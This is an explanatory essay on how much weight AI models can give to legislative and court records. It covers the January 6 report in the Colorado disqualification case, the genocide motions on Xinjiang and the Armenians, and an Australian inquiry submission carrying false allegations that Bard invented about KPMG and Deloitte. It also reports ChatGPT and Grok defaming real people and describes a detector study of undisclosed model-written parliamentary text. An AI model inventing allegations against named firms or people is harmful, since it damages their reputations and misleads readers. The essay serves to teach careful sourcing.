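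Wallace's decision to admit or exclude a finding does not establish whether it is true. She wrote that overruling an objection did not necessarily mean accepting the finding's conclusions, and that she could reject evidence even if no other witness contradicted it. The exclusions were also provisional, since the voters could still show that an exception covered a particular statement.

Shores and colleagues, citing the state's supreme court, write that the trial court admitted 31 findings as public records, but the order of 29 October left 267 findings whole and removed part of another 28. The two figures probably describe different stages of the case. Before the trial, Wallace was deciding which findings the voters could try to use, and 31 may be the smaller number that she finally received or relied on. Neither the order nor the brief explains the difference. A model that finds both numbers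 should explain what each one counts rather than choose the one from the higher court.

### How much the committee's bias should count

After a five-day trial, Wallace found by clear and convincing evidence that Trump had engaged in insurrection, but she ruled that section 3 does not apply to presidents. Both sides appealed. On 19 December 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Anderson v. Griswold* that Trump was disqualified. The majority upheld Wallace's finding on insurrection and reversed her ruling on the presidency. It also held that she had not abused her discretion by admitting parts of the January 6 report.

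An appeal court finds no abuse of discretion unless the trial judge misapplied the law or ruled in a way that was manifestly arbitrary, unreasonable or unfair. Another judge could therefore have excluded the January 6 report and also been upheld.

The majority agreed with Wallace that the first three *Beech* factors weighed strongly in favour of the report. The committee had begun work within months of the attack, employed experienced investigators and held hearings. Reynolds, Rozenshtein and Wittes (2022) noticed a cover dated "December 00, 2022" and a reference to the "Federal Bureau of Intelligence". They attributed these errors to a rush to publish before control of Congress changed hands. The errors are embarrassing but give little reason to doubt testimony that the committee had taken months earlier.

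Bias was the harder question. According to Shores and colleagues' summary of the opinion, the majority saw no error in Wallace accepting evidence about the members' attitudes from Timothy Heaphy, the committee's chief investigator. Heaphy knew the members well, but he was also vouching for his own work. The majority noted that Republicans had largely chosen not to take part after the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, rejected some of their nominees, but did not think this made the report unreliable. The majority held that no single factor was decisive and that the other three outweighed any problem of motive.

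Shores and colleagues asked the US Supreme Court to reject that reasoning in January 2024. They wrote on behalf of eleven former US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, eight of whom Trump had appointed. They argued that courts should consider bias first and exclude any report that comes from a political process rather than an objective inquiry, however prompt and thorough the investigators were. They called the committee's bipartisanship illusory because both of its Republicans had voted to impeach Trump and all its members held the same position on the matter under investigation.

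The argument behind this is good, because thorough work does not correct bias in the choice of what to investigate, and a skilled staff can make a one-sided account more persuasive. The point about the two Republicans is also fair. A committee's unanimity means little if the people likely to disagree are not on it, so the lack of a minority report, where dissenting members give their own account, should hardly raise confidence in the findings.

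The threshold test is a doubtful reading of the cases, though. The *Beech* footnote describes factors that the drafters thought would be helpful, which seems to call for weighing them together rather than requiring each one. Shores and colleagues concede that party disagreement was not decisive in *Barry*. Their test would also exclude almost every congressional report on a subject that divides the parties. Wallace had similarly rejected, in her final judgment, the idea that "any amount of political bias" makes a report untrustworthy.

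A model has even less reason to adopt a threshold. A judge must either admit a finding or exclude it, whereas a model can lower its confidence by different amounts for different findings. The committee's hostility to Trump should hardly affect the model's confidence in when he posted a tweet, which anyone can check. It matters much more for claims about what he intended, and for which witnesses the committee chose to quote at length.

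The US Supreme Court reversed the Colorado judgment on 4 March 2024, in *Trump v. Anderson*. All nine justices agreed that a state may not enforce section 3 against a presidential candidate. The majority said that enforcing it against federal candidates and office-holders is a matter for Congress. The court did not decide whether the report was reliable or whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

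### Rival reports from the same House

Republicans published their own accounts. On 21 December 2022, a day before the select committee's report appeared, five of them issued a report on security failures at the Capitol. Their leader had originally nominated all five to the committee, but Pelosi had rejected two of them. Republicans then won control of the House, and a subcommittee chaired by Barry Loudermilk began to investigate the select committee. The subcommittee's interim report of December 2024 accused the select committee of political bias and recommended that the FBI investigate Liz Cheney, one of the select committee's two Republicans, over her contacts with a witness. Cheney called the allegations false.

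The House created another panel under Loudermilk in September 2025. In January 2026, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee, by then in the minority, marked the fifth anniversary of the attack with their own report on what had since happened to the rioters and to those who had resisted them.

Official status does not help a model choose between these documents, just as it did not help with the Congressional Record's conflicting accounts of the Detainee Treatment Act. Members of the same House wrote all of them, and the majority party decides which appear as the work of a full committee. The change of majority in January 2023 did not change what happened on January 6, 2021. A model also should not put the odds at fifty-fifty just because two reports conflict, since one may have much better evidence on the disputed point.

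The reports also conflict less often than their tone suggests. A report on police planning and a report on Trump's conduct can both be right. Where they do contradict each other, it helps to find the exact statement in dispute and the person who was in a position to know whether it was true.

One well-known dispute is over what Trump did in his car after his speech that day. Cassidy Hutchinson, a White House aide who was not in the car, told the select committee that a colleague had described Trump grabbing at the steering wheel when his security staff refused to drive him to the Capitol. In March 2024, Loudermilk's subcommittee drew attention to the select committee's interview with the driver, who said that Trump had never grabbed the wheel. The driver also said that Trump was irritated and had insisted on going to the Capitol. In its final report, the select committee had already admitted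 that it could not fully reconcile the accounts, and it relied only on Trump's repeated requests to go.

If a user asks whether Trump grabbed the wheel, a model should say that he probably did not, because the driver said he did not and the contrary account was second-hand. It should add that the driver's interview supports the wider claim that Trump wanted to join the crowd at the Capitol. A model that chose one of the two reports as a whole would get one of these points wrong.

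Another dispute is over Trump's supporters' claim that he authorised at least 10,000 National Guard troops before 6 January. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told the Pentagon's inspector general that three days before the attack Trump had asked for enough troops to keep the event safe. Loudermilk's subcommittee published that testimony. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary, had told the select committee that he never received an order to have 10,000 troops ready. Both statements can be true, because a general instruction to keep an event safe is not an order to deploy a particular number of troops. A report that quotes only one of them is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

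Judging a report finding by finding can show that a sentence is badly supported, but it can't show what the committee left out. A report by the committee's opponents can help with this, even if the reader distrusts its conclusions, because they had every reason to look for omissions. If they accept a fact that hurts their case, it deserves more confidence than either report alone could justify, provided that they did not simply take it from the same witness.

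### What a model can take from the trial

A model can copy the approach in Wallace's order by splitting a finding into separate claims, identifying who supplied each one, and giving each the confidence its source warrants. For example, one sentence in the January 6th Select Committee's summary reports that key people who worked with Trump to overturn the election "ultimately admitted that they lacked actual evidence sufficient to change the election result", and that they admitted their plan was unlawful. The sentence attributes both admissions to an unstated number of unnamed people. Before repeating it as fact, a model should check its footnote to find out who admitted what, and in which words.

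Sometimes the records behind a finding are incomplete. *President Trump's Motion for Pre-Trial Rule 17(c) Subpoenas*, filed in his federal criminal case, cites a June 2023 letter in which Loudermilk said that the select committee had failed to archive numerous records. Bennie Thompson, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that the written transcripts were the official record of its interviews, so it had not needed to archive the video recordings. They disagreed partly about what the committee was obliged to keep. A missing video makes it harder to judge a witness's manner, but the transcript still contains the witness's words. It would matter more if a finding had no surviving transcript.

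A model doesn't have to copy the exclusions themselves or the English rule on Hansard. It can read Cipollone's interview, say that he gave it to congressional investigators, and compare it with what other people in the building remembered.

At the trial, each side's lawyers looked for weaknesses in the other's evidence. Kash Patel, a former Pentagon official, testified for Trump that Trump had authorised 10,000 to 20,000 troops. The voters' lawyers cross-examined Patel, and Wallace did not find him credible, partly because no other evidence supported his account. When a model answers a question, nobody argues the other side. If its search returns only the select committee's report, it will have only what that committee chose to include, so on a disputed point it should also search for the other side's reply.

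Wallace also had to reach a decision, and the voters had to prove their case. If their evidence on some point had been too weak, she would have ruled against them on that point without necessarily believing the opposite. A model should therefore not turn "the court did not find that he ordered it" into "he did not order it". A model has no deadline for deciding, so it can leave a question open and say which missing evidence would settle it.

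A model can also go wrong by counting the judgments as independent confirmation of the committee's findings. Wallace heard her own witnesses, but she also relied on parts of the report. If an answer cites both the committee and the Colorado courts for a finding, both may be relying on the same interview.

If a user asks whether the courts decided that Trump engaged in insurrection, a model that retrieves only the last judgment may conclude that the US Supreme Court cleared him, because it reversed the decision against him. A better answer is that a Colorado trial judge found that he had engaged in insurrection, and four of the seven justices on the state's supreme court upheld that finding. The US Supreme Court then reversed the judgment because states may not enforce section 3 against presidential candidates. It neither endorsed nor rejected the finding itself.

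## Motions that declare a fact: votes on genocide

A congressional committee publishes evidence for its findings, so Judge Wallace could go through them one at a time. A chamber that agrees to a motion gives no reasons. Members debate a fixed text and then vote, and two who vote the same way may have different reasons. In late 2019 both houses of the US Congress recognised the Ottoman Empire's killing of Armenians during and after the First World War as genocide. On 22 April 2021 the House of Commons agreed to a motion that people in the Chinese region of Xinjiang were suffering genocide.

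### What agreeing to a motion does

A motion that a chamber agrees to becomes an order or a resolution. The Parliament of Australia's *Motions agreed to* compares an order to a command and a resolution to a wish. A chamber directs its own members, committees and staff by order, and declares an opinion or a purpose by resolution. People often use "order" and "resolution" interchangeably.

An order or resolution of the House of Commons does not normally bind anyone outside the House. In the 1830s a publisher named Stockdale sued Parliament's printers, the Hansard family firm, for libel in a report that the Commons had ordered them to print. The judges held that an order of the Commons alone could not protect the printers, and Parliament had to pass an act to protect them. Some statutes give resolutions legal force, as UK Parliament's *Status of Resolutions of the House of Commons inquiry* notes.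 Otherwise, how a government responds to a resolution is "a matter of politics, not law", said Sir Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the committee behind UK Parliament's *Government should respect Commons resolutions, but they do not change the law* (2019).

An early day motion is weaker still. It is a short proposal that an MP publishes and other MPs can sign, and the House rarely debates it (UK Parliament, *Early Day Motions*). Its text nevertheless begins "That this House", as if the House had agreed to it. One from March 2021 called for sanctions and import bans over the treatment of the Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, and has 17 signatures (UK Parliament, 2021). A model that retrieved only the text might wrongly answer that the Commons had called for sanctions.

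A short list of signatures on an early day motion doesn't mean that other MPs disagreed. Goodhind, in *MPs are Boycotting Early Day Motions*, counted 257 MPs who neither proposed nor signed one between December 2019 and June 2023. Some were ministers or others who do not sign, and many of the rest think the motions are a waste of money. The Commons website said that most early day motions attract only one or two signatures, but the political scientist Philip Cowley checked the database and found that this was true of about 8 per cent, as he reports in The House's *The Professor Will See You Now*.

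### The Commons vote on Xinjiang

Nusrat Ghani, a Conservative MP, moved the motion of 22 April. China had sanctioned her and four other MPs the previous month. According to Hansard (2021), the House resolved that it "believes" Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang "are suffering crimes against humanity and genocide". It also called on the government to meet its obligations under the 1948 UN Genocide Convention.

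The convention defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births within it, and transferring its children to another group. Ghani argued that there was evidence of all five.

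Nobody forced a division when the chair put the question, so there is no count of who agreed. Field (2021), in *UK Declares China is Committing Genocide Against Uyghurs*, reported that Parliament had declared this unanimously. But only one of Parliament's two Houses had voted, and the government, which decides the UK's official position, had declined to call it genocide. Ministers' silence did not mean they agreed. Since the coalition of 2010 to 2015, governments have often treated backbenchers' motions as expressions of opinion that they need not vote against.

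Nigel Adams, the minister for Asia, accepted most of the facts. He had just told the House of credible reports that China had detained more than a million people without trial, forcibly sterilised women and separated children from their parents. Satellite images, survivors, British diplomats' visits and leaked Chinese documents supported many of these reports. But he said that only a competent court should decide whether this was genocide, and that intent is very difficult to prove. Tom Randall, a Conservative who welcomed the motion, thought it probably was genocide but reminded members that "This House is not a court", as Parallel Parliament's *Human Rights* (2021) records.

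Five days later Adams appeared before the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, where Chris Bryant, a Labour MP, asked him about the acts in the convention one by one. Adams said there was evidence that pointed to forced sterilisation. When asked about killings, he said there "very well could be that evidence". An official said there was a lot of credible evidence that China was separating children from their parents, but that it was very hard to be categorical. Bryant then told Adams that he had "just said yes to four elements" of the definition. A model that retrieved Bryant's summary without the earlier answers would overstate what the government had accepted.

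The Chinese embassy called the accusation "the most preposterous lie of the century", according to The Business Standard's *UK parliament declares genocide in China's Xinjiang; Beijing condemns move*. According to CGTN's *China slams British labeling of 'genocide' over its Xinjiang policy* (2021), it also argued that a finding of genocide must follow strict procedural rules and that no single country can arbitrarily conclude that another has committed it. The denial, like most denials of wrongdoing, is weak evidence. The point about procedure resembles the British government's position, but it would be more persuasive if a court could hear the case. China has not joined the International Criminal Court and does not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention. British ministers had also defeated an amendment that would have given British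 judges a role. Because those routes are closed, the lack of a judgment is almost no evidence either way.

The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London led by the barrister Sir Geoffrey Nice, was the nearest thing to a trial. China did not take part. In December 2021 the panel found beyond reasonable doubt that China had committed torture, crimes against humanity and genocide. It based the genocide finding only on measures to prevent births, so it supported Ghani's conclusion but not her claim about all five acts. In January 2022 she moved another motion, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2022), that noted the tribunal's findings and asked the government to assess whether there was a serious risk of genocide. Its wording is more useful to a model than the 2021 motion's because it identifies who made the finding.

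The UN human rights office published its own assessment on 31 August 2022. It found serious human rights violations and concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity. It made no finding on genocide either way.

### The Armenian resolutions of 2019

The House of Representatives passed its resolution on 29 October 2019 by 405 votes to 11, with three members voting "present", according to LegiScan's *Affirming the United States record on the Armenian Genocide* (2019). The Senate approved its own version on 12 December by unanimous consent, with no senator objecting, according to The Washington Times (2019). Neither resolution was law, and the State Department said five days later that the Trump administration's position had not changed.

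*Affirming the United States Record on the Armenian Genocide* (Congressional Record, 2019) contains the House text. The part after "Resolved" sets out policy, which is to commemorate the genocide, reject its denial and encourage education about it. The historical claims are in the preamble, and members who voted yes approved all of them, whether or not they had checked them. The preamble says 1.5 million Armenians were killed, while the US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates at least 664,000 deaths and possibly as many as 1.2 million. The preamble also cites the museum for a remark Hitler supposedly made in 1939, asking who still spoke of the annihilation of the Armenians. The remark appears in only one of the surviving accounts of his speech, and historians disagree about whether he said it. These doubts are good reasons not to quote the preamble as a reference work, but they hardly affect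 the case that there was a genocide.

That case rests on documents and testimony that would be just as strong if Congress had voted the other way. In June 1915 the US consul in Aleppo, Jesse Jackson, reported "a carefully planned scheme to thoroughly extinguish the Armenian race". Leslie Davis, the consul in Harput, wrote the next month that the plan was no secret. Senator Bob Menendez read out both reports, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2019). Historians have compared such reports with Ottoman papers, survivors' accounts and the files of German diplomats. The German files are especially valuable because Germany, as the Ottomans' ally, had little reason to invent atrocities by them.

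Adam Schiff, who wrote the House resolution, slightly overstated the case when he told members that the facts were "undisputed by historians". A few scholars, such as Guenter Lewy, accept that Armenians died in enormous numbers but deny that the government planned to destroy them. The great majority of specialists call the killings genocide, and a model should rely on their work, not on Schiff's description of it.

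Turkey's foreign ministry dismissed the Senate resolution as "devoid of historical awareness" and an example of the "politicisation of history" in its *Press Release Regarding the Resolution (S.Res.150) Passed by the U.S. Senate* (2019). Turkey summoned the American ambassador the next day, according to DW's *Turkey summons US envoy over genocide resolution* (2019). The ministry was right that the resolution was not legally binding, and it had a point about politics, since American relations with Turkey affected when Congress voted. But neither point is evidence about what happened in 1915.

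### Three questions that a model can confuse

When a user asks whether something was genocide, a model may reply with a vote count. It should instead separate what the legislature resolved, what happened, and whether those events meet the legal definition of genocide. The sentences below do this for the two cases.

| Question | Xinjiang | Armenians |
|---|---|---|
| What did the legislature resolve? | On 22 April 2021 the House of Commons resolved, without a counted vote, that it believed Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang were suffering crimes against humanity and genocide. | In 2019 the US House, by 405 votes to 11, and the Senate, without objection, passed resolutions recognising the Armenian genocide. |
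| What happened? | From 2017 China detained Uyghurs and other minorities without trial on a huge scale, probably more than a million people, and used coercion to reduce births. | From 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians en masse, and at least several hundred thousand, perhaps more than a million, died from massacre, starvation and disease. |
| Does it meet the legal definition? | Experts disagree, mainly about intent. An unofficial tribunal found genocide in 2021, and no international court has ruled. | Most specialists conclude that it does. Turkey disagrees, and no international court has ruled. |

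A model can be almost certain of its answers to the first question and very confident that both sets of abuses took place. It should be less confident about the legal label for Xinjiang than for the Armenians, even though politicians in both debates used the word "genocide" with equal conviction. Doubt about the label should not make the model less confident about the events. Adams refused to say "genocide" but accepted that there was mass detention, so an answer that the British government "does not accept the allegations" would misrepresent him.

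### When a large majority is evidence

Agreement among 405 politicians from rival parties is stronger evidence if they judged the question independently. The Marquis de Condorcet set out the mathematics of group judgment in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each judges independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy their answer from one report, the majority will be right only as often as the report is.

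The MPs who debated Xinjiang relied on many of the same sources. At least five speakers cited one study by the Newlines Institute, an American think tank. Ghani attributed it to 50 experts, while two other members attributed it to more than 30.

Ghani misstated one of her statistics. In her opening speech, which Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Nusrat Ghani and Charles Walker* (2021) reproduces, she said that Xinjiang accounted for 80% of all the birth control devices inserted in China. She had just said that insertions there had risen by 60% from a little over 200,000, which makes about 320,000. If that were 80% of the total, China would have had only about 400,000 insertions in a year, far too few for a country of 1.4 billion people where the device is among the most common contraceptives. The figure comes from the researcher Adrian Zenz, who had subtracted removals from insertions.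 The rise in Xinjiang is still evidence of a campaign against births, but agreeing to the motion did not correct the 80% figure.

In December 2020 the Foreign Affairs Committee, with Ghani sitting in, took evidence from the president of the World Uyghur Congress, a human rights barrister and a UN special rapporteur. Members who had questioned witnesses were better placed to judge than those who had only seen the briefing papers, so their agreement should count for more. But nobody counted the vote, so a reader can't tell how many of them took part. Members also had a reason to agree that was unrelated to the evidence. Ghani ended the debate by asking them to back her unanimously to prove that Parliament "will not be cowed" by China's sanctions.

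Adams's admissions are better evidence than the vote. His government wanted to keep trading with China, so he had a reason to play down the abuses, and his department's diplomats had visited Xinjiang.

In Washington, the outcome changed much more than the evidence did. Chris Smith, a Republican, recalled that the Speaker had dropped a similar resolution in 2000 because the Clinton administration objected. Another resolution left committee in 2007 but never reached the floor. The House finally voted less than three weeks after Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in Syria, and many members mentioned the offensive. Elections also mattered. Schiff said tens of thousands of his Armenian American constituents had waited decades for the vote.

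On 5 December Senator Kevin Cramer blocked the Senate resolution, the third Republican objection to it. He supported its "spirit" and had sponsored a similar one in the House, but he objected because President Trump had just been negotiating with Turkey's president. A week later nobody objected, and the resolution passed. A model that took the Senate's position as evidence would have had to change its answer about the events of 1915 within that week.

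Abstentions and votes against a motion can mislead in the same way. Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, voted "present" on the Armenian genocide resolution. Her office said that she accepted the academic consensus on the genocide and was protesting against its use as a "political cudgel", according to The Hill's *Omar comes under scrutiny for 'present' vote on Armenian genocide*. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN office's assessment of Xinjiang. Several of the states that voted no had close ties to China, and the vote was not evidence that the detentions had not happened.

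## False allegations in a submission to an Australian inquiry

Unlike a motion that a chamber has passed, a submission to a committee has only its author's endorsement, even after the committee publishes it on the parliament's website. In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics sent a parliamentary inquiry two submissions that falsely linked large accounting firms to scandals. Google's chatbot Bard had generated the allegations, and the committee published them.

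The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, which has members from both houses, ran the inquiry. The inquiry opened in June 2023 to examine alleged misconduct at large accounting, audit and consultancy firms, including the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), according to Parliament of Australia's *Ethics and Professional Accountability*. The press often called it a Senate inquiry, and Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* named Senator Richard Colbeck as its chair. But Colbeck said the incident happened "not in a senate committee, but in a joint committee", according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*.

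The confusion probably arose because a Senate committee was investigating consultants at about the same time. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* for that inquiry lists a submission from three of the same academics. A model that relied on the news reports could easily attribute the allegations to the wrong document.

### Invented scandals at real companies

James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, used Bard for research. Information Age and *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023) describe the main errors.

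| False claim | What was true |
|---|---|
| KPMG was complicit in the underpayment of workers at 7-Eleven, and several partners resigned. | KPMG's only link to 7-Eleven was a data integration project, and no partner lost a job over it. |
| KPMG audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal. | KPMG had never been the bank's auditor. |
| Deloitte was involved in a financial planning scandal at the bank NAB. | There was no such Deloitte scandal. |
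| The liquidators of Probuild, a failed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audits. | Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and faced no such lawsuit. |
| Deloitte audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie. | Grant Thornton did. |
| Deloitte was Westpac's auditor at the time of a scandal. | Deloitte had never audited Westpac. |

Most of these claims linked a real accounting firm to a real company that had been in trouble. Richard Pye, the Clerk of the Senate, said the contents had "seemed plausible". Anyone who checked only whether 7-Eleven workers had been underpaid would have found plenty of confirmation. The authors' expertise would also have reassured readers, since accounting professors normally know how to find out who audits a large bank. But the original text cited Bard, so anyone who read the references could have known to be cautious.

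The errors came to light only after publication, when the firms complained. *KPMG complains about AI false accusations* (2023) reports that KPMG's Australian chief executive, Andrew Yates, objected that false information had gone on the public record, "protected by parliamentary privilege", and that others had then reported it as fact. Deloitte's general counsel, Tala Bennett, wrote to the committee to correct the claims about her firm. Deloitte's statement that it had never audited Westpac was much stronger evidence than a denial of wrongdoing usually is, because a listed bank names its auditor in its annual report and anyone could have checked.

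Guthrie apologised on behalf of all the authors and wrote that he now realised AI could produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". His colleagues clarified in a revised submission that he was the one who had used Bard.

On 3 November 2023 the committee issued a statement on AI in submissions (Parliament of Australia, *Media Releases*), warning that AI "may present serious risks to the integrity and accuracy of work" if nobody checks the facts rigorously. Its final report a year later, Parliament of Australia's *Ethics and Professional Accountability* (2024), made 40 recommendations, none of them about AI in submissions. The first was that the government should not let PwC tender for its work until all the investigations under way had finished. Bard's errors therefore did not discredit every allegation against the Big Four, and a model should not take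 the academics' apology to cover more than the claims they withdrew. Colbeck thought the parts written without AI were sound.

### What publication by a committee adds

In Australia, parliamentary privilege protects statements in written submissions as well as speeches, whether or not they are true. Nobody certifies that a submission is true. Colbeck said committee staff had limited capacity to check this, and Pye said they did not routinely use software to detect AI-generated text.

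Publication by the committee is almost no evidence for an allegation, because the committee would have published the submissions just as readily whether Bard's claims were true or false. Any support for the claims has to come from what the authors knew and the sources they cited.

A citation can easily hide who made an allegation. The Parliament of Australia lists submissions from an individual called John Ferguson, a company in the EY group and the Department of Veterans' Affairs in the same format, and identifies each file by a long code instead of its author's name. If a footnote gives only the parliament's name and a link, a reader may assume that the committee, or even the parliament, found the allegation to be true. Sometimes the reader can't identify the author at all. For example, the committee withheld the name of the person who wrote Submission 75, which EY and three other companies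 replied to.

iTnews reported that the academics' submission had to be withdrawn, but *Appendix 1* to the Parliament of Australia's final report still lists the original versions of submissions 32 and 33, marked "superseded", below the new ones. "Submission 32" can therefore refer to a document with the false allegations or one without them, so an answer that cites it should specify the version used.

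The firms' replies are also separate documents. All of the Big Four answered submission 32, but a search that returns only the original version of the submission will miss their replies. Replies can also arrive late. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* for another inquiry lists, for one submission, an "adverse comment response" received in October 2025 and a second received in March 2026, so a copy made in January 2026 would have included only the first.

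A submission can be correct even if someone has replied to it. The Treasury's submission to the 2023 inquiry drew sixteen replies, more than any other on the list. A model that finds a reply should read it before deciding how much to change its answer.

### Repeating an allegation about a named person or firm

Identifiable people can lose clients or jobs because of a false claim that partners resigned over wage theft, whereas a wrong figure for women's share of the workplace does little harm to any particular person. A model should therefore require more confidence before repeating the claim about the resignations. The greater harm should not change how confident the model is in the claim, because it does not make the claim less likely to be true.

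If a user asks which scandals KPMG has been involved in, the model should leave out the 7-Eleven claim. If the user asks about 7-Eleven, or has already read the submission, the model should say that the claim is false and came from Bard. The model should still discuss allegations against companies, because the investigations into PwC were real.

Repeating an allegation from a submission can also be defamatory. Privilege protects the person who makes the submission, but someone who repeats the allegation elsewhere is generally liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source. They need their own defence. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 gives one to people who publish a fair and accurate report of a committee's meeting without adopting the substance of the allegation. The states and territories also have a defence for fair summaries of papers that a parliament publishes,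 but it fails if the publisher was not honestly trying to inform or educate the public.

A chatbot could easily fall outside these defences. If it writes that KPMG partners resigned over wage theft at 7-Eleven and adds a link to the parliament's website, it has adopted the allegation. If it names the academics but omits their retraction, a court might well find the summary unfair.

In 2025, two courts treated false statements by chatbots differently. In May, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it had falsely described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The judge held that a reasonable person in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. She also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault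 and that he could not recover damages. In September, a court in Hamburg granted a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely written on the social network X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group that relies on donations. The court treated the statement as xAI's own.

Neither ruling covers summaries of parliamentary material. The Georgia case comes closer, since the journalist wanted a summary of a court document, but ChatGPT's allegation wasn't in that document. By contrast, a chatbot could summarise the original submission 32 accurately and still repeat a false allegation. It seems unsettled whether the defences for fair reports would protect the chatbot's developer.

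### How much parliamentary text models already write

The academics had cited Bard, but other writers do not disclose their use of a model. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for such undisclosed text in 4,209 British written statements from Hansard, dated 2021 to April 2026, and 13,565 Swedish motions, dated autumn 2021 to April 2026. The paper sometimes calls the British statements motions too. Ministers issue these statements, so the British results provide little evidence about backbenchers.

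To build a detector, the researchers took 1,400 texts in each language, written before the public could use ChatGPT. They had a model summarise each text and write a new one from the summary. They used Google's Gemini for the Swedish versions, and both Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for the British ones. They then trained a program to tell the human paragraphs from the model-written ones. The program gives each word and two-word phrase a weight, positive if models use it more and negative if people do, and adds up the weights. If the total is zero or more, it classifies the text as model-written. For example, "United Kingdom" raises the total and "UK" lowers it.

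The program was right on 95 per cent of the English paragraphs it had not seen before and 97 per cent of the Swedish ones. It wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3 per cent in Swedish. The researchers therefore counted only results with totals well away from zero when they searched the newer texts paragraph by paragraph. They also classified each text as a whole.

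| Texts | Flagged as a whole | With at least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

None of the texts disclosed the use of a model. The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and read every text that contained one.

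The 15.5 per cent figure probably overestimates model use. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so nearly all the British detections in 2021 and 2022 must be false alarms. The false alarm rate still rose from 2.4 to 3.5 per cent, perhaps because ministers were writing about different subjects. If the rate then stayed at 3.5 per cent and the program missed nothing, about 12 per cent of the statements in early 2026 contained model-written paragraphs. The true share would be higher if the program missed some, and lower if the false alarm rate kept rising.

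The detector may also account for some of the increase over time. Suvanto and colleagues trained it on the output of recent models, so it may detect model-written text from 2026 more easily than from 2023. But the share of whole British texts it flagged rose about ninefold between 2025 and the first four months of 2026, and false alarms on whole texts from 2021 were very rare. Ministers' offices were therefore very probably using models more.

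The program detects style and cannot determine whether a statement is true. It may flag a paragraph of correct figures because an official asked a model to tidy it up, and it may miss a false paragraph that a minister wrote unaided. A flag is therefore a reason to check a statement's sources, but not to reject the statement.

### How a model's error can come back as an official source

If the accounting firms had never read the academics' submissions, the committee might have cited the 7-Eleven claim in its report, and a newspaper might have quoted the report. A later model could then have found the claim in a submission, a committee report and a newspaper, and treated these as three independent sources. Each new citation would have made the claim look more authoritative, even though all three documents depended on Bard's output, which had no evidence behind it.

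A *Guardian* investigation in September 2026 found at least 39 documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians that misdescribed real studies or cited ones that did not exist, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). Some committee reports had cited submissions whose sources mostly appeared to be invented, according to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*. Such a citation doesn't prove that the committee relied on an invented study, because the committee may have cited another part of the submission. A model has to read the passage to see what the committee cited.

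Officials may also read a model's summary of a submission instead of the submission itself. RNZ (2024) reported that Australia's corporate regulator had tested AI for summarising submissions to parliamentary inquiries, including on the government's use of consultants, because reading them all had become too onerous. If a summary leaves out the references, officials lose the easiest way to discover that a cited study doesn't exist.

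Company reports can also feed false claims back into AI systems. KPMG, a target of the false allegations in 2023, later published a report on AI in business that contained made-up case studies about UBS, the British National Health Service and other organisations, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The head of GPTZero, the company that found them, warned of "secondary hallucinations", errors that people and AI systems pick up from reports they consider credible.

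A model can avoid being misled in this way by tracing a claim to its origin, as with the findings in the January 6 report. If a submission cites a study, the model should check that the study exists and supports the claim. If the study doesn't exist, the citation gives no reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Sometimes a submission is more reliable than the official report. In 2025 Australia's communications minister published a report on age-checking technology in support of the country's social media ban for under-16s. *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (Týden.cz, 2026) says that a submission to a later Senate inquiry identified at least two faulty citations in the report that looked like AI inventions, and that *The Guardian* found six with errors. The report's writers said they had used ChatGPT to edit the text but not to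 produce the citations. Whatever caused the errors, a model that ranked the minister's report above the submission because the report was official would have been wrong about those citations.

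## Experiments on whether models favour official sources

A model that trusted the Australian minister's report because it was official would show source preference, a tendency to accept a claim because of the name attached to it. Researchers have measured this tendency with invented registries, real newspapers, imaginary doctors and hotel booking sites. In most of these experiments, models followed the sources that sounded more authoritative. Following such a source is a mistake only if it deserves less weight than the model gives it, and few of the experiments tried to find out whether it did.

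### Two tables and a date of birth

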